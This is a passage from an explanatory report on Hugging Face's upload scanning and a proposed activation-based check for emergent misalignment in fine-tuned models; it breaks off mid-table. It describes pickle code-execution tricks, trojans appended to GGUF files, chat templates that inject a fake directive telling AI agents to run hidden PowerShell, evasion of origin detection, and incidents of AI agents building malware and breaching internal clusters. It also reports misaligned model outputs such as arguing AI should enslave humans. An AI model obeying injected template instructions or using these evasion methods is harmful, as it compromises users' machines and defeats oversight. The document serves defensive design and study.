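# Adding misalignment checks to the scanning of models uploaded to Hugging Face

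## How Hugging Face scans uploads today and what those scans cannot see

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, the largest public site for sharing trained machine-learning models. Anyone can publish or download models there. Each model has its own repository, a folder with a version history. The repository contains the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted), configuration files, and a README page on which the publisher describes the model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and the number has since passed three million. Most have very small audiences. After Wu's team excluded repositories less than six months old or smaller than 300 MiB, 967,002 remained, and only 66,909 of those had at least two likes.

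Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses, code hidden in model files and leaked passwords. These scans do not detect whether a model's training, on purpose or by accident, has made it give dangerous advice or deceive its users. A misalignment check would run alongside the existing scans and would have to detect this behavior.

### Base models and derivatives

Training a large language model from scratch costs too much for most people, so they modify one that a lab has already released. The released model is the base model, and the modified version is a derivative. "Base model" can also mean, more narrowly, a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, but here it means only the starting point.

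Developers usually make a modified version of a base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Each training step changes the weights a little. If training can change all the weights and the developer publishes the complete new set, the upload is a full fine-tune. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and so does every full fine-tune of it.

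A LoRA adapter is far smaller. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation: the developer leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a correction to them. The weights come in large tables, or matrices. Take one of them, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so about 16.8 million numbers. The correction to W is the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Leaving out a scaling factor, the changed matrix is

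W′ = W + BA

B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many as W. The adapter is the file that holds all these thin matrices. Nobody can run it without the base model, because BA is only a change to W.

People also make derivatives by merging the weights of several models into one set, or by compressing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop. Compressed models mostly circulate in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into a single file for programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama.

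### One commit, from the push to the badge

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a small open model and uploads it to the Hub. The commit (a saved set of changes to the repository) contains the weights as a safetensors file, the same weights in an older format as `pytorch_model.bin`, a configuration file and a short Python script. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit triggers a scan, so if the owner replaces a file next week, Hugging Face scans the new version too.

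Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that compares a file's contents with signatures of known malware. Within a few minutes, the file gets a badge that reads "ok" or "infected". A file without a badge is still in the queue, or its scan failed. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the repository until the owner removes the file. Cisco, the company behind ClamAV, now scans every public file with an updated version that also recognises risky code in common model file formats.

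The virus scan may not cover every file. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 gigabytes, but the malware page listed no limit in July 2026. If the limit exists, ClamAV skips many of the largest weight files on the Hub.

`pytorch_model.bin` needs its own scan because it is a pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a program that reads the file's instructions without executing them and extracts the imports, which are the names of the outside functions the file loads. The Hub shows this list next to the file and highlights suspicious-looking imports. Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that its lists of safe and unsafe imports are a best effort.

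Suppose the uploader has left a working access key in the Python script. On each push, a program called TruffleHog picks out strings that look like passwords or keys and tries them with the service they belong to. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the owner gets an email only if the key works, and a key can fail this test because of something like a network error. The email does not cancel the key. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes a pipeline that covers all repositories and all commits. Even so, Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 credentials that still worked in 6,003 of the Hub's public datasets, presumably including some whose owners had ignored an email.

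Outside companies also scan these files. The security firm Protect AI has done so since October 2024 with its Guardian scanner, which catches "pickle, Keras, and other exploits", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the firm. Keras is another machine-learning library whose model files can contain code. JFrog, a software supply-chain company, added its scanner in March 2025. VirusTotal (2025) announced that October that its results would also appear on the Hub's file pages, with a link to the full report.

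A visitor who opens the file list sees verdicts from several scanners for each file. In the example, the safetensors file will most likely have a clean row, while `pytorch_model.bin` may have a highlighted import. As *SafePickle* (2026) points out, the scans show a notice but leave users to decide whether to trust the file. That decision can take a lot of work. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated one such warning, on a model from the language-processing library flair that has had more than a million downloads. Before concluding that the model was harmless, they went through its operations by hand and then through the library's source code, which few users will do.

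### Code in a pickle, numbers in safetensors

Python's pickle module saves an object by writing out a series of small instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file means carrying the instructions out. Most of them are dull (make a list, put this number in it). But some import a function by name and others call it, and the function can be almost anything on the machine. A few lines are enough to show it:

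```python
import os, pickle

class Model:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (os.system, ("echo hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Model())
pickle.loads(data)
```

`__reduce__` is a legitimate feature. A programmer uses it to specify which function Python should call, and with what arguments, when it rebuilds the object. Here the function is `os.system`, which hands a command to the operating system. Without the bookkeeping, the saved data on a Linux machine amount to this:

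```
GLOBAL    posix system
UNICODE   echo hello
TUPLE1
REDUCE
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` fetches the function, which is named `posix.system` on Linux. The next two lines prepare its argument, and `REDUCE` calls it. Loading the file therefore prints "hello" on the user's screen before they have done anything with the model, and an attacker would replace that command with a harmful one.

An import scan finds `posix system` in this file at once, but it has more trouble when an attacker hides the import. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes pickles that first tamper with a registry Python uses to look up functions, so that a later instruction fetches the dangerous function without the file ever naming it. Other attackers pack the pickle into an archive that the machine-learning library will unpack but the scanner will not. Qin's team tested three scanners, including the one Hugging Face uses,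 and none could read those files.

A safetensors file has no instructions to carry out. It starts with a number that gives the length of the header, then comes the header, a piece of structured text of at most 100 megabytes, and after that nothing but the weights. An entry in the header looks like this:

```
"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096],
                  "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}
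```

With this information, the loader can copy the first 33,554,432 bytes after the header into a table of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers. No field in the header can refer to a function. If somebody wrote `os.system` in place of the weight matrix's name, the loader would only produce a matrix with that name. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the format as pure data "without any embedded executable logic".

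That protects only the weight file. Some models come with their own Python code, which runs when the model is loaded, whatever format the weights are in. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) covers this risk separately for that reason. An attacker can also ask the user to run a script. In May 2026, a repository imitating an OpenAI release reached the Hub's trending list with more than 200,000 downloads. Its `loader.py` file fetched password-stealing malware (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026).

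Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, had nevertheless become the default format for distributing models on the Hub by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) attributes 95.7% of adoptions up to then to Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool, and 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after using it. A repository with both formats, like the one in the example, is therefore not unusual.

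The share of repositories that still contain pickle files depends on which repositories are counted. In March 2025 Kellas's team examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them; 21% had no other format. Qin's team later applied a similar download threshold, but only to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. This suggests that most new, popular uploads arrive without a pickle, which is good for security but also means that the import scan has nothing to list for them. The two figures don't measure a change over one year, because the earlier count included repositories of every age.

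### What "suspicious" covers

Protect AI has published the largest totals. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about seven issues per affected model. If each affected model has its own repository, about one repository in 27 was flagged.

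Protect AI treats any code that can run at loading as a risk "regardless of intent" and labels it suspicious, arguing that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The label therefore covers code that steals credentials, but also a researcher's model with an unusual layer that the library can only rebuild by calling a function, so the figure of one repository in 27 is not an attack rate. The policy is defensible for a company deciding what may enter its own network, but it produces many false alarms for people browsing the Hub.

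JFrog (2025) built its sales pitch on that complaint. It claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives (false alarms on harmless models) that other scanners on the Hub produce. It separately claims that more than 96% of all models on the Hub labeled "unsafe" by pickle scanning are harmless. Both claims come from a vendor promoting its own scanner, but there is good reason to take the general complaint seriously, as Hugging Face does. On its *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog, Hugging Face notes that "code contained within model weights is not always malicious". JFrog gives the example of the Python function `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by name. Scanners flag it because attackers use it, but ordinary image-recognition models use it too.

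Qin and colleagues collected the scan results that Hugging Face shows for pickle files in popular new repositories: 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. About a third of these files therefore had a caution label. The team then tested PickleScan, the program that produces those labels, on 706 harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177 (25.1%). The harmless files included all 21 that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe.

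The 25% false alarm rate is a share of harmless files, while JFrog's 96% is a share of flags, so the two figures are consistent. If a site has 10,000 harmless files and ten malicious ones, a scanner that flags a quarter of the harmless files and all ten malicious ones raises 2,510 flags, of which 99.6% are false. When nearly everything on a site is harmless, even a fairly careful scanner will raise mostly false alarms. A check for misalignment would have the same problem.

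The scanners also miss malicious models. JFrog describes a model labeled safe whose pickle downloaded a second, malicious model from another repository during loading. In its documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, JFrog says that some models Hugging Face marks as dangerous are harmless and that some malicious models are not marked. Analyzing the file more closely helps a good deal. The scanner built by Qin's team tracks what a pickle does with each function it imports. On the team's benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

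### The Malspark scan of November 2026

The most complete scan of the Hub on record looked for attacks that do not rely on pickle. Düzgün (2026) reported on it for the security project Malspark in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. On 26 November 2026, the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories. Of these, 226,310 were GGUF repositories, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

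GGUF is a data format, like safetensors, and loading a GGUF file runs no Python. The file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata, a table that lists the tensors (the blocks of weights) and their positions, some padding, and the weights. The attackers exploited two parts of this layout.

The chat template, stored in the metadata, is a small Jinja2 program that assembles the conversation into the exact text the model receives. The user doesn't see this text in the chat window, so a template can add an instruction without the user knowing. Anyone can in principle read a template, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports a scan that parsed 572,184 of them without running any. Repositories in the safetensors format also have chat templates, in a separate file.

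The other is the end of the file. Programs like llama.cpp ignore anything after the last weight listed in the tensor table, so an attacker can append an entire Windows program there without changing how the model runs. This trick fails in safetensors because the loader rejects any file that its declared tensors do not fill exactly. Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files for such leftover bytes. Finding them does not require reading the weights, only comparing the file's size with the endpoint given by the header and tensor table. It is less certain that the November scan made this comparison for every GGUF file on the Hub than that it read the templates.

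Two accounts uploaded the five models. The first, Mir2k, uploaded two of them, on 22 and 24 November, with a Windows trojan stored after the last tensor. In one model the trojan was compressed, which left no recognisable signature. The chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the owner replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan stole browser passwords, could record keystrokes and the webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the machine was idle.

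The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system directive telling any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. Malspark could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

ThreatRoundup notes that antivirus engines and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but downloads had continued in the meantime, and Faisal cites a later count of 2,807. KIberblick found that one of the files was still available from Ollama's library. The title of the Malspark report overstates the harm by referring to "victims", and Düzgün concedes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even loading the file did nothing by itself, and the number of machines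 the trojan reached is unknown.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but comparing that with Protect AI's 51,700 offers little reassurance because the two counts measure different things. Protect AI counted files that could run code, for any reason. Malspark counted confirmed attacks of a particular kind, which would not have included a malicious `loader.py`. The dates in the Mir2k case are more useful than the totals for designing a future check. The owner added the trigger days after the first upload, so a hub that scanned each model only on arrival would have found clean templates. Hugging Face is right to scan at every commit, and a new check would have to do the same.

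### A clean file with a misaligned model in it

In all five Malspark cases, the harmful part was text or a program that a person could find in the file and read. gguf-radar can even rebuild a clean version of an infected file without changing the weights. That leaves open what to do when the weights themselves are the problem.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can cause broadly harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions on subjects other than programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned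 answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans or recommending something dangerous as a pastime. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

Two control models show what caused the misalignment. One was trained on the same kind of task but with secure code in the answers. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. Both models stayed harmless. The insecure code therefore cannot be the whole explanation; it also mattered that the assistant in the original examples was deceiving someone who had asked for help. Another variant misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain trigger word and otherwise seemed normal, so testing such a model with a few questions could miss the problem.

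GPT-4o is not available for download, but the team got a weaker version of the same effect in open models, including a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights. If somebody published such a fine-tune on the Hub as a safetensors file, ClamAV would find no malware signature, there would be no imports to list, TruffleHog would find no keys, and Guardian and JFrog's scanner would find no code to analyze. Every badge would be clean, and each would be correct about what it covers. The harmless control model, fine-tuned on secure code, has the same base model, so its weight matrices have the same names, sizes and positions, and the two files' headers can be identical. The files differ only in the weights that follow, and no one can tell by looking at billions of slightly different numbers which model recommends the overdose.

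In July 2026, the menu beside Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page listed five scans: malware, pickle, secrets, Protect AI and JFrog. None of them examines how a model behaves. Protect AI and JFrog come closest, with tests for "architectural backdoors" in TensorFlow and ONNX files, which contain the model's sequence of operations along with its weights. An attacker can add an operation that changes the output whenever a certain input arrives, and a scanner can find it by inspecting the sequence. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code adds no operation, so this kind of inspection would not detect it.

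The Hub's information about how models behave comes mostly from their publishers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags like "abliterated" or "uncensored", which advertise that someone has removed the safeguards. He writes that how the platform applies its content policy to these models has become a more pressing question since Nvidia bought the platform. Tags reveal only what publishers want to advertise, and a developer who has accidentally caused emergent misalignment with a careless set of training examples may not know there is anything to declare.

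Looking for the problem in the model itself requires running the model or comparing its weights with those of its base model. When a language model runs, it splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through the model's layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer uses its weights to compute new vectors, called activations, from the ones it receives. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. This whole computation, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. A model needs one forward pass to process a prompt and roughly one more for each token of its answer, so a test that only reads activations from the prompt takes much less compute than one that requires an answer.

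Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so the same prompt leads to different activations. Pick one layer and a fixed set of prompts. For each prompt, subtract the base model's activation vector from the fine-tune's, and average the results. The average, call it Δ, is the shift that fine-tuning has caused at that layer. A misalignment direction is a direction d along which misaligned fine-tunes of a given base model tend to shift, and researchers have found such a direction recurring across fine-tunes that learned from quite different harmful data. Given d, the score of a new upload is the length of its shift along that direction:

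s = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. For example, let d be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A fine-tune that has shifted by (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Another that has shifted just as far, by (4, −3), scores 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, because its shift is in a direction unrelated to misalignment. Real fine-tunes will not separate this clearly, so somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the hub flags a model. To do that, they need a collection of fine-tunes whose behaviour they already know.

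## Preparing an upload for a check: format, base model and safe loading

An antivirus program can scan any file on the Hub, but computing the score s requires an upload that runs as a language model and that model's base for comparison. Many repositories lack one or the other, so a hub would have to identify the uploads that have both before computing any scores.

### Picking out the language models

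The Hub also holds image generators, speech recognisers and many small classifiers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models and found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most recorded derivatives.

If the hub used the pipeline tag, a label for a model's task, to select only "text-generation" models, it would miss some of the most important ones. In Hugging Face's *Models*, the site's public listing, the popular chat model Qwen3.8-27B is labelled "Image-Text-to-Text" because it accepts pictures as well as text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 has the same label, but two GGUF versions of it are labelled "Text Generation". Qwen3.5-4B-3D-Coder has no task label. The hub can't safely copy a missing tag from the parent model either, since Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child have different tasks in 23% of linked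 pairs.

The library name removes some of the doubt. A model made for diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, can go straight away. For the rest, the best evidence is usually `config.json`, the file that describes the model's architecture. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, print the one from a small chatbot called rockchatbot. It includes these lines:

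```
"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small",
"architectures": ["GPT2LMHeadModel"],
"model_type": "gpt2",
"n_layer": 12,
"vocab_size": 50257
```

`LMHead` stands for language-modelling head, the last part of the network, which produces next-token probabilities. A text classifier with the same architecture would have `GPT2ForSequenceClassification` there instead. Most language models on the Hub use Hugging Face's transformers library, which needs this file to load any weights, so few working models lack it.

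Ajibode's team trained classifiers to fill in missing metadata from the repository's tags and the names of the settings in `config.json`. The classifiers predicted the correct pipeline tag for 91.3% of models and the correct model type for 97.7%. They did not use the values of the settings, so a hub that reads the `architectures` line should do better.

Two kinds of upload need an exception. An adapter usually comes with `adapter_config.json` instead, and many GGUF repositories contain only the GGUF file, which has the architecture in its metadata. Some models pass every test but are still not worth checking. A likely example is `tiny-random-BambaForCausalLM`, which Ajibode and colleagues mention as a widely downloaded model with missing metadata. Its name suggests a test file full of random weights. It still makes sense to keep doubtful cases, because mistakenly keeping an image classifier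 wastes only one attempt at loading, while dropping a chat model means nobody checks it.

### Finding the base model

Publishers can name the base model in the README, and the Hub turns this into a tag such as `base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B`. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 such links between fine-tunes and their parents. They relied on these links without checking them, so their count includes any that are wrong and omits every fine-tune whose publisher didn't name a base model.

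Estimates of how much is missing vary widely. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no README or one with no useful information about the model they came from. A manual check of 500 READMEs suggested that fewer than half of the remaining models named their actual parent. Many named only the root, the original model at the top of the family. Ajibode and colleagues looked at 317,133 language models and found that methods that rely on declared links could reach 83% to 92% of them. However, more than half of the entries for how the publisher had made the derivative (by fine-tuning, merging or compressing) were empty. That matters less here, because a scanner can recognise an adapter or a GGUF file from the file itself.

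Even a correct tag can lead to the wrong comparison. Suppose Anna fine-tunes a Qwen model on insecure code, and Ben fine-tunes Anna's model on recipes. Ben's tag correctly points to Anna's model. If the scanner subtracts Anna's weights from Ben's, only the effect of the recipes remains, and Ben's model passes with the misalignment from Anna's model still in it. The family counts that Laufer's team published imply that 40,922 of the 191,072 linked fine-tunes (21%) were, like Ben's, made from another fine-tune.

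The scanner should therefore follow the tags upwards until it reaches a model with a calibrated check, since each base model needs its own calibration. This makes READMEs that name only the root less of a problem, but the root can still be the wrong choice. If a lab has released both a raw model and a chat version made from it, a fine-tune of the chat version should be compared with the chat version. Otherwise the comparison will include all of the lab's chat training.

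A few model families are the base for most new derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and their derivatives, and found that by February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen models and 11% on Meta's Llama models. A hub would still need dozens of calibrations to cover Qwen properly, because the Qwen3 series alone has 66 models.

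When the tag is missing, the weights themselves can identify the base. The scanner first reads the upload's header and keeps only the base models whose matrices have the same names and sizes. Then it takes one matrix W from the upload and the matching matrix W₀ from each candidate, and computes

r = ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖

Here ‖W‖ is the size of a matrix W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so r is close to 0 for the true base. For two unrelated matrices of similar size, r is about √2 (1.41), because the squared size of their difference is about the sum of their squared sizes. This gap is so wide that comparing one or two matrices is normally enough to tell whether the base is the true one. The safetensors header gives each matrix's position, so the scanner can read one matrix of about 34 megabytes without reading the rest of a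 14-gigabyte file.

The same calculation exposes a false tag. It can't show which of two models came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* adds a directional score, also computed from the weights, to determine the order. The score moves almost steadily in one direction during fine-tuning, though only in one of the layer types that the researchers tested. A hub would rarely need this score, because if a hobbyist's upload closely matches a Qwen release, it is fairly clear which came first.

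A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the neurons inside a layer, along with the matching rows and columns in neighbouring matrices. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the model behaves exactly as before, but r becomes large for every candidate. The check should report such an upload as "base unknown", and this result should not look like a pass.

### Adapters, full fine-tunes and GGUF files

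An adapter is the easiest form to handle, provided that the scanner reads its settings. `adapter_config.json` gives the name of the base model and the scaling factor that the earlier formula left out. The full version is

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where r is now the rank, the number of columns in B, and α is a number the developer chose. With a rank of 16 and an α of 32, the correction counts double. A scanner that forgot this would test a weaker version of the model than the one people use. Done correctly, the work is light: the scanner can keep one copy of the base model in memory and swap the adapters in and out.

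The base model named in an adapter's settings is often a copy that someone other than the original developer published. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other people's models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. If an adapter was trained on Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, its tag leads to that copy, and the scanner has to go one step further to reach the Qwen original.

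A full fine-tune needs no assembly. The scanner compares its header with the base model's, and if the names and sizes match, the two models are ready. Sometimes the sizes differ slightly because the developer has added a few tokens to the vocabulary, which adds rows to one or two tables. The scanner can leave those rows out of the comparison.

GGUF files are harder because most of them contain rounded weights. In one common format, 32 weights share a step size, and each is stored as one of 16 whole multiples of it. If the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.0312 is stored as 3 steps, or 0.03. If fine-tuning had moved that weight to 0.0318, it would still be stored as 0.03, and the change would be lost. Some changes survive because they move a weight across a rounding boundary, but rounding still distorts the signal that both kinds of check measure. Merging models also distorts it, although Laufer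 and colleagues found merges much rarer than other derivatives.

Where possible, it is better to check the uncompressed model that the GGUF file came from and apply the result to both. Lambert and Brand similarly leave GGUF files, and those in Apple's MLX format, out of their derivative counts because most are repackaged copies for local use.

But the publisher supplies the link to the original, and an attacker could compress a misaligned model and name a harmless one as its source. To rule this out, the Hub can compress the named source with the same program and settings and check whether the weights match. If the original isn't on the Hub, the scanner has to expand the rounded numbers and work with those.

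### Copies, and what Xet storage already shows

The Hub lists a hash for each large file, and in practice two files have the same hash only if every byte is the same. If the Hub has already checked a file with the same hash, it can reuse the result. The three identical Qwen copies in the Malspark case would have needed only one check of their weights.

However, file hashes miss many copies. Saving the same weights as five files instead of three changes the hashes, and so does adding a comment to the header. Hashing each matrix separately would solve this for safetensors files.

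Xet, the Hub's storage system, cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, hashes each chunk and stores each distinct chunk only once. It chooses where to cut based on the content, so a line inserted near the start of a file doesn't shift every later chunk. Hugging Face can therefore already look up which chunks any upload shares with its base.

It is tempting to think that this is a weight comparison for free. For a full fine-tune it is almost worthless. A 64-kilobyte chunk holds 32,768 two-byte weights, and it matches the base only if all of them are unchanged. Even if training had altered just one weight in a thousand, scattered at random, the chance that a given chunk stayed the same would be

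0.999^32768 ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵

Practically every chunk would be new, whether the developer had trained the model on insecure code or on recipes.

Chunks are more informative when training leaves whole matrices unchanged. Developers often train a LoRA adapter on only some of the matrices and then merge it into the base model. If they save the result in the base model's number format, the other matrices stay identical, and the scanner can use the shared chunks to identify and skip them. It still has to read the changed weights to find the direction of the change.

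Xet could also save work when a publisher edits a repository. If the publisher replaces only the chat template in a GGUF file, as Mir2k did, nearly all the file's chunks will stay the same. The hub could then keep its result for the weights and recheck only the template.

### Loading a stranger's model

A misalignment scanner would load every eligible upload automatically, which makes it a convenient target. An attack might resemble the case in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's investigation of an account that published a supposed fine-tune called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` on 24 November 2026. Its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. An AI agent had built the model, and when the agent tried it out, the program posted the agent's own keys to the Hub.

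Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, and the model had no pickle file for a scanner to flag. This version searched for the folders and database settings of a model-serving system, so its author was apparently targeting automated machines. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

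In both models, `config.json` pointed to Python files that the account had supplied. If a user allows custom code, the library runs such files before it reads any weights. A scanner that called the library this way to find out whether the upload was a language model would run the malware. All the sorting described above therefore has to treat the files as plain data, which is possible because the configuration and the safetensors header are both text.

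Transformers and diffusers block custom code unless the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. A scanner would leave it off, but that isn't enough. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three serious flaws that let a repository run code anyway. Diffusers checked for custom code and loaded the model at separate points, so a repository could pass the check and still run its code. One variant worked even on files already saved to disk, so downloading everything beforehand would not have prevented it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026. Zafran Security, the firm that found them, also reported a similar flaw in transformers, the library a text scanner would most likely use.

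Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines during routine automatic processing. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, took over the machine, collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters. Mascellino identifies the agents as OpenAI's models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but the attack is a warning for anyone planning a new scanner, which would also automatically process files uploaded by strangers.

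The check only works on derivatives of base models that the hub has already calibrated, and the hub has trusted code and a trusted configuration for those base models. It would be safer for the scanner to build the base model from these and copy only the weights from the upload. The scanner can also use the base model's chat template, since an uploaded template may be malicious. According to ThreatRoundup, the template in the first fake model also tried to run code. If a repository offers only pickle files, a separate, isolated machine would first need to convert them to safetensors.

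With this design, the scanner will test something different from what users run if a repository's own code or template changes how the model behaves. The hub would have to examine those files separately and limit its verdict to the weights.

Isolation is still necessary because the programs that read weight files and drive the GPU (the processor that runs the model) can have security flaws. One machine should download a specific version of the upload without opening it. Another, with no internet connection and no credentials, should load it, return a few numbers and then be wiped. An attacker who broke into the second machine would find little to steal and have no internet connection to send it over.

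### How many uploads could go through

Only some of the steps have published counts, and they don't fit together neatly.

| Group of uploads | Count | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All public model repositories | 3,273,389 | Düzgün, November 2026 |
| Language models, including classifiers | 317,133 | Those that Ajibode and colleagues studied; not a full count |
| Derivatives of Qwen, Google and Meta models | about 310,000 | Estimate explained below |
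| GGUF repositories, which overlap with the rows above | 226,310 | Faisal, November 2026 |
| Derivatives left after removing copies | unknown | Would require comparing hashes across the Hub |
| Derivatives that load without their author's code | unknown | Would require trial loading |

The estimate of 310,000 combines figures from two Hugging Face reports. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 82,506 derivatives of Google models and 151,448 of Qwen models. The Qwen total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. By the autumn report, Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). That growth is plausible, since the summer report gives a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

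The total is imprecise because it counts these companies' image models and many derivatives that are compressed copies, while leaving out smaller families and every upload without a tag. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred thousand repositories, roughly a tenth of the Hub, could go through a check once somebody had calibrated it for their base models.

Few of the 310,000 derivatives have many users. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that only 97,940 of 2,942,466 public model records, or 3.3%, had more than 100 downloads. If the same share applied to the derivatives, about 10,000 of them would have more than 100 downloads.

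## Checks that run the model and read its activations

Once the Hub has matched an upload to its base model, it can run both on the same prompts and read their activations without generating any answers. If misaligned fine-tunes change the activations in a recognisable way, the Hub could check a few numbers per upload instead of collecting and judging answers, which is slow. In laboratory tests, this works very well on fine-tunes that resemble the calibration examples. It does much worse on full fine-tunes and on some models it wasn't calibrated for, and the Hub hosts many of both.

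### One upload, from weights to score

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) developed the most thoroughly tested version of this check in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They meant it for developers monitoring a model during training, but a hub could apply the same steps to a finished upload.

The scanner loads the upload's weights into the base model's own code and gives the model 115 fixed prompts. Most are ordinary questions, from "Explain how a neural network learns through backpropagation" to a request for help with loneliness. Fifteen put pressure on the model, for example to agree with the user. The scanner wraps each prompt in the chat template, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and runs a single forward pass. It keeps one activation vector from that pass, taken at the last token in one chosen layer. The model computes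 the first word of its answer from this position, so a change in how it responds should already show there.

The average of the 115 vectors is h̄. The hub has computed the same average for the base model, h̄₀, once and stored it. As before, the shift is

Δ = h̄ − h̄₀

The hub also stores a set of directions, each a vector of length 1. The upload's drift along direction dₜ is the score described earlier, divided by the length of the base model's average:

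sₜ = (Δ · dₜ) / ‖h̄₀‖

The division makes the drifts comparable between models, whose activations can differ in length by a factor of about 80. The hub has fitted a small program to fine-tunes with known behaviour, and this program uses the drifts to predict the upload's misalignment rate, the share of its answers that would be misaligned. If the predicted rate is above a threshold, the scanner flags the upload.

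Here is the whole calculation with two prompts and activations of only three numbers:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 2) |
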